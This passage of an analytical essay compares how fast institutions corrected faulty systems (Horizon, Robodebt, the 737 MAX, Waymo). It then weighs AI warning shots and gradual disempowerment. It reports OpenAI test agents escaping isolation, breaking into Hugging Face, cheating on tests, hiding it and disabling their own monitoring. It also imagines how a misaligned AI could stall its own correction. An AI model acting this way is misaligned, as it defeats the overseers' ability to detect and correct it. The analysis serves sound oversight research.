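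The fault came back, with 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 6 November another Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic, and a video of it circulated widely. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. In a statement to KQED, quoted in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the department called Waymo's driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety".

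California banned Waymo from its freeways six days after three of the company's cars entered roadworks on 5 November, but seven months after the first known incident. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), but by 17 November it had stopped freeway rides in all five areas of the country that had them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was still working on a repair at the end of the month. The closed-lane incidents injured nobody, so there was nobody to compensate.

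### Grounded after the second crash

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had a program called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was dangerously high. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

Boeing and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reminded pilots how to respond. In November, pilots at American Airlines complained to Boeing that nobody had told them MCAS existed. In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over a fleet life of about 45 years, or about one every three years. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

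The next crash came 19 weeks after the first, on 10 March 2019, when an Ethiopian Airlines MAX went down, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day and European regulators followed. The FAA said on 12 March that it had no basis for doing the same, but grounded the MAX on 13 March, when satellite data showed that the two planes had followed similar paths. The MAX stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $500 million for the families of the dead, to defer a criminal charge.

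| Case | First harm or danger | First credible complaint | Official denial | Correction | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 1999 | 2000 | Until 2019 | Prosecutions ended in 2015, court ruling in 2019 | More than £1.7 billion by October 2026 |
| Robodebt | 2015 | By late 2016 | Until 2019 | November 2019 | Refunds from 2020, further payments approved in 2026 |
| Dutch benefits | As early as 2005 | 2014 | Until 2019 | October 2019 | At least €30,000 each |
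| 737 MAX | 29 October 2018 | November 2018 | Until 13 March 2019 | Grounded 13 March 2019 | $500 million for families in the 2021 agreement |
| Exam grades | 13 August 2020 | July 2020 | Until 17 August 2020 | 17 August 2020 | Better grades, no money |
| Waymo | 11 April 2026 | 20 April 2026, inside the company | Played down in November 2026 | Restrictions in April and May, state order on 11 November | No reported injuries |

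The most complicated systems were not the slowest to be corrected. Robodebt ran for four years even though anyone who had worked irregular hours could understand what was wrong with it. The possibility that nobody will understand future AI systems is a real problem, but solving it would not guarantee that faults are corrected quickly.

### Who has to prove that the computer is wrong

From the mid-1980s, English prosecutors who relied on a computer's records had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed this rule in 1999, the year Horizon's installation began. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, had argued that most computer errors are either easy to detect or come from wrong data. After the repeal, courts presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't.

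The presumption that a computer is right can be badly wrong in the cases that reach a court, even if the computer is nearly always right. If 12,000 branches balance their accounts every month and the software gets 99.99% of those accounts right, it will still get about one account a month wrong.

False shortfalls in a year: 0.0001 × 12,000 × 12 ≈ 14

If theft causes another 40 shortfalls a year on top of those caused by software errors, about a quarter of the accused subpostmasters are innocent. The software's reputation for reliability comes from the 140,000 or so accounts that balanced, which the court never sees.

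An innocent subpostmaster could rarely produce evidence that Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, was faulty, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held that evidence. In 2007 the Post Office won a lawsuit against Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Yorkshire, over a shortfall of about £25,000. He represented himself and could not show what was wrong with Horizon. The judge ordered him to pay legal costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him. The 555 subpostmasters who later sued together could obtain technical records and pay an expert to study them. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the legal presumption that computers work correctly.

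Robodebt put the burden of proof on the public without going through a court. People had to find payslips from as far back as 2010 to show that they owed nothing. Internal legal advice assumed that anyone with a debt calculated by averaging income must have failed to report a change in income. The royal commission called this "an extraordinary assumption", in a passage reproduced by Self-Employed Australia.

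California's ban on Waymo, by contrast, lasts until the company shows the department that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo has to find the bug itself, and any delay costs it money. In the 737 MAX case, the burden of proof shifted partway through. Critics had to convince the FAA that the plane was unsafe until it was grounded 19 weeks later, when it became Boeing's job to show that it was safe.

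Putting the burden on the operator also has a downside. Waymo calculates that its cars are involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to Potter. If that also held on freeways, passengers who switched to human drivers during the ban would be in more danger. But much of Waymo's record comes from city streets, so it is weak evidence about freeways.

### What separated the fast cases from the slow ones

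| Case | How people were harmed | Their standing | Who held useful records | Substitute | Cost of admitting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | One by one | Respected until accused | Post Office and Fujitsu | None for the accounts | Very high: false convictions |
| Robodebt | One by one | Low | The department, and people with old payslips | Checks by staff | High: lost savings and refunds |
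| Dutch benefits | Mostly one by one | Low, many from migrant families | Tax authority | Checks by staff | High: refunds and discrimination |
| 737 MAX | Many at once | Mixed | Boeing and crash investigators | Other aircraft | High for Boeing and the FAA |
| Exam grades | All on one morning | Mixed, with many influential parents | Schools and Ofqual | Teachers' grades | Moderate |
| Waymo | In public view, no injuries | Mixed | Waymo, police and witnesses | City streets and human drivers | Low for the state |

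Six cases are too few to show how much each of these differences matters, especially since the slow cases share most of the disadvantages. But the exceptions show that some explanations are incomplete.

Harm that reaches many people at once is easier to recognise. Pupils across England opened their results on the same morning and compared them within minutes, but helpline staff told many subpostmasters that nobody else was having trouble. Yet the 300 Dutch families lost their benefits at around the same time and still waited more than five years for justice. Their shared lawyer helped expose the pattern, but 300 families had little political influence.

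Low social standing helps explain why governments ignored welfare recipients and migrant parents. It explains Horizon less well, because many subpostmasters were trusted in their villages until the Post Office accused them of theft. In all three slow cases, the system's mistake made its victims look dishonest, so their complaints sounded like excuses. A lowered exam grade or a car among traffic cones didn't make anyone look dishonest.

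An institution can stop using a faulty system more easily if it has a substitute ready, but that doesn't mean it will want to. Ofqual could restore the teachers' grades quickly because it had already collected them. Australia could have gone back to having staff check each case, but it carried on with Robodebt. The Post Office needed an accounting system to keep its branches open, but it could have stopped prosecuting people without replacing that system.

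Admitting an error gets harder the longer an institution denies it. If Robodebt had collected its A$750 million at a steady rate over four years, stopping after six months would have meant refunding about A$94 million. Each year the Post Office waited, it would have had more false convictions to admit. Officials who have defended a system for years must also explain what they knew and when, so they can't simply announce the fault as a discovery, as they could have when they first learned of it.

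That may be why outsiders did so much of the correcting. A court exposed Horizon's faults. Australia's royal commission was an election promise by the party then in opposition, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. California's officials had not built Waymo's cars. By contrast, the FAA, which had certified the 737 MAX itself, was among the last major regulators to ground it.

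The exam case shows that an institution can also correct itself quickly if enough voters are angry at once and the policy is too new for anyone's career to depend on it. Waymo's freeway service was also new. It was less than a year old at the time of the June recall, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, so few people had come to rely on it.

### Cases that nobody hears about

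All six of these cases became news, so they are not a random sample, and an average of their correction times would mean little. They exclude the many small faults that companies repair within hours without publicity, which makes institutions look slower than they are. They also exclude faults that nobody has exposed, which makes institutions look faster. Lloyd reports that the British authorities have now announced an investigation into software that branches used before Horizon. If it finds that the software caused false shortfalls, people will have waited more than 25 years to learn this.

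None of the six systems acted to prevent its own correction, and all the denials came from people. Horizon did not rewrite its error logs before an investigator arrived, and Robodebt did not change its formula when journalists examined it. A misaligned AI that acted to stay in use could help the people denying its faults by answering every complaint with a plausible explanation, paying off the few victims who had good lawyers, and keeping each loss too small to be worth a complaint. Correction would probably take longer than it did with passive software, although people who discovered the deception might react more strongly than they would to a bug.

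It would be unwise to wait for complaints to form a pattern if an AI were avoiding correction. A pattern formed in the exam case because Ofqual's formula disappointed a huge number of people on a single morning, but such an AI would spread the damage over years. Independent records would still help if the AI could not alter them, just as flight recorders are useful because the airline and the manufacturer can't edit them after a crash.

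Requiring the operator to prove that a system is safe would also help, because a regulator can then withhold permission without knowing what the fault is. This protection is weaker than it was against Waymo, because an AI could write its owner's safety case or behave well only during tests. A substitute that people keep in working order is harder to defeat. If schools collect teachers' grades every year, a government can stop using a grading formula without working out what is wrong with it. It still helps if the officials who decide whether to stop using it did not choose the system and have never defended it.

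Under a rule like the one that ruined Castleton, a pension saver who doubted her statement would have to find the fault among millions of trades. A regulator could instead require the firm to show each year what its balances would buy in retirement, using records held by a separate bank, and bar it from taking new customers if it could not. The firm's AI might still mislead the regulator, but the saver would no longer need to understand the trades.

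## When an alarming incident leads to correction

The US regulator let the 737 MAX fly for 19 weeks after its first crash, then grounded it three days after the second. Many people who expect society to get dangerous AI under control are counting on a similar incident to alarm enough people that companies and governments change course. Others think such an incident may never happen, or that people would fail to act on it. The best test of these views so far is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out on their own.

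### Eight criteria for a useful warning

In 2026, the researchers who imagined armed robots suppressing a crowd set out eight criteria for predicting whether a warning shot will succeed. They count a warning shot as successful only if it leads to effective action against superintelligence.

| Criterion | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event happens | Defenders fix the weakness before anyone attacks |
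| Timely | People can still act on it | A pandemic overwhelms governments while AI companies carry on |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | An army keeps its use of AI secret |
| Sudden | The shock comes within a short time | Armed drones spread a little every year |
| Unexpected | It surprises people whose minds need changing | Everyone has heard for years that hackers could cut off the power |
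| Attributed to AI | People believe AI caused it | Nobody can tell whether AI helped to design a virus |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Generals see what AI can do and want more of it |
| Available response | Someone has a workable policy ready | Politicians adopt whatever is easiest |

A pandemic that someone started with AI's help would be visceral, sudden and unexpected, but people might never connect it with AI. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and nobody has established where the 1918 flu began. A virus designed with AI might look no different from a natural one. An AI company could search its records for the conversations that helped the attacker, but it might not have kept them or might not want to reveal them. Even if the link to AI were clear, there might be little backlash, because people would want AI to help develop vaccines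 and watch for the next outbreak.

The researchers expect even less backlash from military AI. The US military began developing its Maven Smart System, which analyses surveillance data, in 2017, and about 80,000 personnel now use it. Image recognition made targeting ten times faster, and language models have made it another five times faster. Commanders have seen large benefits and no obvious drawback. Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with cutting casualties by up to 30%, and a public that sees machines destroyed instead of soldiers will probably ask for more machines. A sudden leap in drone software might frighten governments that had fallen behind, but many would respond by trying to catch up.

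Cyberattacks are easier to attribute, but their effect on the public varies a lot. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the southeastern United States. The company shut the pipeline down, and drivers queued for petrol. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours and drew little attention abroad. After an AI-assisted attack, companies can also argue that defenders need better AI. Anthropic made this argument in 2025 to explain why it kept developing Claude after hackers had used it. The researchers accept that people might stop believing this argument if the disruption went on long enough.

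They conclude that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response. But people have sometimes acted when an event met only some of the criteria. Refrigerants and aerosol sprays damaged the ozone layer over decades, and nobody could see or feel the damage. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed on a treaty to cut the chemicals responsible. The hole was unexpected, scientists soon identified its cause, and manufacturers could develop substitutes.

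The researchers also set a high standard for success. If an AI-assisted pandemic led governments to check every order of synthetic DNA, the researchers would count the warning as a failure because companies could still build superintelligence, though someone who worries mainly about bioweapons would call it a success.

### Repairs that work for a while

How people respond to an incident also depends on whether engineers can fix the fault. If engineers can fix every fault, however capable AI becomes, no fault does lasting harm. If they can fix none, the faults keep causing trouble, and people may be alarmed enough to stop developing AI while it is still fairly weak. Some AI safety researchers argue that the greatest danger lies between these extremes, where repairs reassure people for years and then stop working once AI is too capable. They call the effect U-shaped because outcomes are good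 at both extremes and bad in the middle.

In a simple model, companies build AI of increasing capability, from level 1 to level 10, and each level has one serious fault. Engineers can repair the faults up to level r but none above it. An unrepairable fault causes a catastrophe at level 8 or higher, but only alarm at lower levels. After a certain number of alarms, people stop building more capable AI.

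If they stop after three alarms and r is 0, the alarms come at levels 1, 2 and 3, and everyone is safe. If r is 5, the alarms come at levels 6 and 7, and then a catastrophe comes at level 8.

| Alarms before people stop | Safe because people stop in time | Catastrophe | Safe because every repair works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r from 0 to 6 | r from 7 to 9 | r = 10 |
| 3 | r from 0 to 4 | r from 5 to 9 | r = 10 |
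| 5 | r from 0 to 2 | r from 3 to 9 | r = 10 |

People who react quickly face catastrophe at fewer values of r, but even they are in danger if repairs work until just before the end. They also can't determine r from the record of successful repairs. After seven of them, r could be 7, which means catastrophe at the next level, or 10, which means no catastrophe at all.

The argument is weakest when it assumes that a fault nobody can fix will alarm people into stopping. Chatbots that flatter their users are a counterexample. According to the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, companies had still not managed to fix this in August 2025, months after well-publicised cases of psychosis and suicide. People kept using the chatbots anyway. Lasting faults may lead people to stop only if they are also severe.

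Engineers can learn more from a fault if they find out why it happened. In 1967 a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 during a launch rehearsal. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could identify the probable cause (damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe) and work out why the fire had spread so fast in the cabin's pure oxygen. Six of the seven missions later sent to land on the moon succeeded. The website contrasts NASA with AI companies, which usually retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without learning exactly what caused it. That kind of fix is much weaker evidence that the next, more capable model will be safe.

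### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its experimental models' hacking ability by launching about 10,000 agents in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. METR's president, Chris Painter, later told senators that roughly 1,200 of the agents had found a common message board, where they swapped over 70,000 messages and files, as Liu reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). About 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face. Painter said the agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and spent days trying to hide it, and that the attack was an offshoot of a more ambitious goal.

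The intrusion lasted about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents seemed to be looking for answers to the test and had accessed five customer datasets. Perrigo reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026) that for several days nobody at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing. OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July and published a detailed report on 26 August.

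METR investigated with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, but their work was incomplete and limited in scope, according to Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months. In terms of the model above, it might help show whether the next repair would work.

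Such investigations may get harder. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told the senators that in 2025 researchers had seen an OpenAI model reason partly in a form humans could not fully understand, and that nobody yet had a reliable way to monitor such a system.

### The industry asks for more AI

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, many AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The signers included Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, and OpenAI and Google signed later. The following Monday, dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop open tools for cyber defence.

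They had a reasonable argument, since models that refuse every request about hacking can leave defenders worse off. Hugging Face said it could detect the intrusion only by using a Chinese open-weight model, because a closed model had refused to help.

But better defences do not explain why OpenAI lost control of its agents or stop another company from losing control of its own. Open models also carry risks, because users can sometimes remove their safeguards and nobody can recall every copy. Perrigo reports a common estimate that open models are three to six months behind the best closed ones. If that is right, models as capable as the ones in the July attack should become available to download between October 2026 and January 2027.

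Anthropic did not join the alliance. Dario Amodei said he would not support a ban on open models, but called for the government to test every model above a certain capability level before release. Within a week of OpenAI's announcement, companies had used the same incident to argue for more AI in defence and for more government testing.

### Senators pay attention

Congress reacted more slowly. On 10 September, seven weeks after the announcement, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and gave OpenAI three weeks to answer 16 questions. He called the company "reckless" for not doing more once its researchers knew what the agents were doing. On the same day, Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Bernie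 Sanders had announced his bill to ban superintelligence that week. The break-in was not the only cause of this response, because Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic two days earlier.

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. He had invited Sam Altman, who declined to appear. Hobbhahn told the senators, "These are our warning shots." Hawley suggested making AI companies pay for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that criminal laws often require proof of intent, a requirement that is hard to apply to an AI agent. He wanted Congress to consider strict liability for cases where agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. A company would then have to pay even if nobody could show that it had been careless.

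Several senators worried that China would pull ahead if the United States slowed down. Ruben Gallego replied that a government that severely restricts the internet was unlikely to let rogue agents operate freely in its economy.

Congress often discusses problems without acting on them. ABC News notes that in 2024 a bipartisan group of senators recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI development and safeguards, and that Congress did little in response. A bill to protect children online has also stalled repeatedly, despite support from both parties. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the proposals senators discussed after the break-in.

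### The companies make promises

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced several.

According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company has until 31 December to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it has to have minimum standards for those controls in place. It should also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews whether the company is keeping its promises.

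Dates make it easier for outsiders to see whether a company has broken a promise. But the accord does not say when the auditors must finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if the audit took years.

The government's own experts could check some of this work. But PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House had asked officials at the federal centre for AI safety, an independent part of the Commerce Department, to report informally to a White House office. That might help their findings reach people with power, but it could also pressure them to play down a problem that embarrassed the president.

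### Courts and regulators

The lawsuits are more likely to lead to legally binding restrictions. On 29 September an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group wants the court to forbid OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's computers without permission, and it isn't asking for money. OpenAI says the case has no merit.

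California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, arguing that it misled the public about its safety practices and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with the rights of a whole community. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that "every major AI lab" has found, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

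The state wants up to $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation of its law on unfair competition. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which is a trivial sum for OpenAI. Counting each of a million misled users instead would bring it to $5 billion. California courts have sometimes counted in a similar way. In 2022 an appeals court approved $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson by counting its misleading communications about pelvic implants one by one.

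Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits it made from the violations. Such an order could matter more than the penalties. But it would apply only to OpenAI, so unless its rivals feared similar lawsuits, they could keep testing agents as they do now.

A month before the break-in, the federal government had already shown that it could act forcefully without a disaster. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes how the Trump administration used export controls in June to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models from public access. Officials worried that such models could help hackers. That line of models was back on the market by November, when Anthropic announced that a newer version, Fable 5.2, was generally available.

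### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI delayed the release of a model after the break-in. It also said it was isolating its tests more strictly, limiting their internet access and adding monitoring. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI has created a framework for identifying agents that stop following its instructions or goals.

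These measures probably reduced the risk of an identical break-in, but they did not solve the wider problem. In September OpenAI paused training after agents escaped again. In October it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable their own monitoring. This pattern fits the middle of the U-shaped argument, but it also fits a more hopeful explanation, that the company was searching harder and so finding and fixing more faults.

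The table grades the break-in on the eight criteria. The grades are rough.

| Criterion | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Pass | It happened. |
| Timely | Pass | Companies and governments can still change how they test and release AI. |
| Visceral | Fail | Nobody was hurt, and few people outside technology use Hugging Face. |
| Sudden | Pass | The attack took days, and OpenAI announced it all at once. |
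| Unexpected | Mixed | Safety researchers had long worried about an escape like this. Most other people had not. |
| Attributed to AI | Pass | OpenAI said that its own agents did it. |
| Backlash | Mixed | Senators and California turned on OpenAI, while much of the industry asked for more AI. |
| Available response | Mixed | Experts had proposed tests, audits and liability, but Congress had not agreed on any of them. |

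The incident drew a stronger response than might be expected for one without victims. It led to Senate inquiries, two lawsuits, an accord and some changes at OpenAI, although other events that autumn contributed to several of these. Perhaps senators and state lawyers need a less visceral warning than most voters do, because their job includes reading technical reports. The response was weakest on binding rules, where public anger would have helped most. If a similar break-in had closed hospitals, it might have led to a law by now, but there is no way to check.

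### COVID-19 and other disasters

Pessimists often point to how little COVID-19 changed. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concentrates on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or more deadly. Nobody has to be sure that such research caused the pandemic to see a case for banning the most dangerous work. Even if there were only a 1% chance that it did, and using the low estimate of 15 million deaths, the expected toll would be

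0.01 × 15,000,000 = 150,000 deaths.

Few scientists do this research, and the website's authors think it has had negligible benefits, so a ban should have done little harm. In August 2025 the research continued largely unrestricted worldwide, though the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it. The authors suspect the pandemic may even have made a ban harder by making the issue more political.

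Using COVID-19 to judge whether warnings work is somewhat unfair to people who think they do, because the pandemic's origin was never clearly established. Governments also responded to the disease on an enormous scale, closing schools and businesses and paying for vaccines that arrived within a year. But they neglected to prepare for the next pandemic. If a rogue AI did serious damage, people might likewise shut it down but let the development of more capable AIs continue.

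Other disasters did change policy. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid, which killed more than 100 people. Congress had been considering a stronger drug law since 1933 and passed it less than a year after the deaths. The law required companies to show the government that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Two years later, after more collisions, Congress created the agency that became the FAA.

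A nuclear accident can prompt change even if it kills no one. Nobody died in the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979, but the US regulator paused new operating licences for months, and within a year the industry had set up its own body to inspect plants. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Germany shut its oldest reactors within days and soon decided to close the rest, while France kept relying on nuclear power. Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement and had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out its reactors, so its politicians had a plan to return to.

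A strong response can still do harm. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that air pollution from the power plants that replaced Germany's reactors was killing about 1,100 people a year. The book's website gives the example of the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which Iraq's government had not carried out. Some American officials had wanted to topple that government for years and used the attacks as a reason. According to the website, politicians who already want to ban superintelligence could use a minor AI disaster in the same way.

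These cases show that disasters can lead to binding rules, but not how often they do, because people remember the disasters that changed the law and forget many that didn't. In the successful cases, investigators could explain what had gone wrong, somebody had already prepared a response, and a government could stop sales of the medicine or shut down a plant. After the Hugging Face break-in, there was no agreed explanation of why the agents behaved as they did, and Congress had several competing proposals rather than one nearly ready.

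### Whether small incidents add up

Most AI incidents will probably be less alarming than the break-in. People could decide to act after enough small incidents, or they could get used to them.

The book's website predicts the latter. According to the site, some people thought around 2010 that the world would take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape, but when AIs did both in laboratory tests, the response was "a collective shrug". Each later attempt may be a little more competent, but by then people will be used to them. Armed drones and robots have become familiar in much the same way. Police drones dropping tear gas caused only regional outrage, and there was no worldwide alarm when Ukraine captured a position in April 2026 using only unmanned machines.

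Attention can fade quickly even if nobody stops caring altogether. If each incident gets half as much news coverage as the one before, then all the later incidents put together will never get more than the first one did:

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

An incident that is clearly worse than the others could break the pattern, or someone could break it by adding the incidents up. The number 80 in California's complaint is alarming because it covers many incidents that would each have made little news.

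Small incidents have already prompted some action. In October a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that this led to the first action by the White House's AI task force. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force told AI companies to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Officials may have taken the visa applications more seriously because they followed the break-in.

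In aviation, learning from small incidents can prevent large ones. In 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood their instructions and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them and shares the lessons with every airline. The system can work without public alarm because the people who read the reports are looking for patterns.

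AI companies have less reason to be open. A company that reports losing control of an agent may face a lawsuit, as OpenAI did, or lose customers to a rival that kept quiet. People also can't learn from incidents they never hear about. One witness at the September hearing described an AI-assisted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, which failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. He also said that many small and medium-sized American utilities lack the staff or money to monitor their own networks.

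## Whether resistance that comes late can still work

After the Hugging Face break-in, Congress had the power to make OpenAI change how it tests agents, but its members did not agree on what to require. In a slow scenario, people may agree on what to do only after they have lost the power to do it.

People can be very willing to act and still have little leverage. Suppose the pension firm's rivals have all adopted its AI, and the losses have grown until almost every saver is furious but has nowhere better to put their money. The regulator could close the firms, but nobody remembers how to run a pension fund without the AI, and millions of retired people need a payment next week. Savers had more leverage years earlier, but hardly any of them wanted to use it then.

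People who expect to fail also try less hard. The homeowners near a planned data centre each expected to gain £100 from going to the council meeting, at a cost of £20. If they think there is a 90% chance that the council has already made up its mind, the expected gain falls to

0.1 × £100 = £10

and they stay at home, even if the council was in fact undecided. Daniel Hunter, who trains activists, says in Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) that many people feel too small and isolated to do anything. He often has to persuade them that they can act at all before he can teach them how. Cebul (2025), in *Nonviolent Action Against Democratic Erosion*, likewise warns American activists against "cynical defeatism".

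People who see their leverage shrinking may hurry to use it. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI. The studios still needed writers, which might not be true ten years later.

### Why institutions have needed people

Kulveit et al. (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that institutions have served people partly because they needed them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Culture has depended on people to create and pass on ideas, so ideas that ruined their followers tended not to last. As AI takes over these roles, institutions can keep running smoothly while responding less to what people want. This can happen without any AI disobeying anyone, so Kulveit et al. think making each AI do what its developer intends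 would not be enough to prevent it.

David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and one of the co-authors, told interviewer Rob Wiblin in August 2025, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He thinks democracy spread because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had stronger economies and armies. If machines do the work and the fighting, governments no longer have that reason to treat people well.

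Oil states offer a partial test. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments with large oil revenues have less reason to look after their citizens, and that the same would be true of governments funded by taxes on AI. The paper exaggerates when it says that most people in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Oil money makes it easier for a government to neglect its people, but strong institutions can prevent that. But Norway still needs people to do most of its work, so its example doesn't show whether such institutions would survive full automation.

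The paper proposes taxing AI by the token, the small unit of text that language models process, while governments still have an incentive to. Such a tax would make governments more dependent on AI for revenue, so citizens would need a secure claim on the money. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The dividend is very popular, yet in 2016 the governor cut it by about half, and the state's supreme court let the cut stand.

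### Why the economy, culture and the state could weaken together

People have often used one kind of influence, whether economic, cultural or political, to make up for the lack of another. Children in American mines and mills had no bargaining power in the early 1900s, but Lewis Hine's photographs of them helped turn the public against child labour. Public opinion then influenced Congress, which restricted child labour nationally in 1938.

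Kulveit and his co-authors fear that AI could weaken all three at once. Workers who have lost their jobs can't strike, so they ask the government for help. But the government gets most of its revenue from AI companies and most of its advice from AI. The workers then try to win over other voters, but AI produces most of what those voters read and watch. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes a possible result, an AI-run bureaucracy that is effective but gives citizens no way to take part in governing.

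Culture may be the hardest of the three to defend. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people can in principle recognise that they have lost income or political power, but not that AI has gradually changed what they value. They would notice only that they wanted different things, so they might never feel a loss that would make them resist.

That goes too far, since people often notice cultural change and complain about it, as many Americans already do about AI in daily life. The links between the three can also protect people. Voters with money can pay for journalism they trust, which helps them elect governments that protect their income. The argument therefore needs something to start the decline, which could be competition between companies and countries, as in Critch's Production Web. It also needs AI to keep improving until it can do nearly all the work, because people who remain essential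 to even a modest part of the economy keep some leverage.

### How much a strike can stop

Suppose that human labour supports 60% of a country's output and AI produces the rest. If 20% of workers go on strike, output falls by

0.60 × 0.20 = 12%.

If human labour supports only 5% of output, the same strike removes

0.05 × 0.20 = 1%.

In the second economy, a strike by every worker would stop only 5%, less than half of what a fifth of the workers could stop in the first.

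The calculation assumes that strikers are as productive as other workers, that nobody replaces them and that their absence doesn't disrupt anyone else's work. The last assumption is often badly wrong. In late 1978 tens of thousands of Iranian oil workers, a tiny fraction of the country's workforce, went on strike and cut production from about 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million, which helped bring down the Shah within months. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) reports that in February 2020 striking hospital workers in Hong Kong forced the government to close all but three of its border checkpoints with mainland China.

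A highly automated economy could have such workers too. If one worker in a hundred maintained the AI's power supply, they might be able to stop most of the other 95% of output. But their employers would know this, and could automate those jobs first or train replacements. When American air traffic controllers went on strike in 1981, President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them and kept most flights running with supervisors, military controllers and non-striking staff.

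### How people have brought down governments without weapons

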